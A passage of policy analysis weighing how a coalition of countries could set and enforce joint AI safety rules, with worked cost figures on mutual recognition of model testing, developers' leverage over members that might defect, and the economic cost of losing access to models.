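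Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". It would commit members to keeping AI under human control, being open about risks, allowing independent checks and keeping AI from bad actors. But the United States is a G20 member, and hours before Burnham set out his plans at the United Nations, Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). A smaller group without the United States could agree on stricter rules, though it would have less influence over American companies.

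Joint rules would be cheaper with mutual recognition, under which one country's institute tests a model and the others accept the result. If five countries each ran a $60 million programme, the developer would pay $300 million a year, and if they tested in turn, the last country would wait five months for each model. With mutual recognition, the developer would pay $60 million a year and testing would take one month. However, the developer might choose the most lenient institute, so the countries would need a common set of minimum tests and the right to repeat them.

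A coalition can also lose its leverage if a large member leaves. Suppose a joint security rule would cost the developer $2.5 billion a year, while leaving all five countries would cost it $2.9 billion. If Australia dropped out, leaving the other four would still cost about $2.6 billion, so the developer would comply. If Japan dropped out instead, leaving the others would cost only $2 billion, so the developer would leave. It could therefore spend nearly $500 million a year persuading Japan to defect, perhaps by offering early access to new models, and still save money.

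The countries could make defection less tempting by passing laws that take effect only when enough of them have joined. No country would then have to go first and face a developer's withdrawal alone. Members could also agree to give each other a year's notice before leaving.

The most serious danger is that developers refuse the conditions, betting that the coalition won't give up their models. If half of workers use AI and each gets 3% more done, as assumed earlier, losing every model would cost the five economies about $215 billion a year. Three developers that each gave up $2.9 billion would together lose $8.7 billion, less than a twentieth of that. Washington could also exclude the group. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The export-control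 directive that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had already shown how quickly the administration could cut off foreigners.

Downloadable models would reduce the loss considerably, especially in office work, where a model a few months old is usually good enough. The coalition could jointly test and host one before its rule took effect. It could also start with a rule that costs developers little, such as one requiring incident reports and shared testing, because no developer is likely to give up $2.9 billion a year to avoid spending $60 million.
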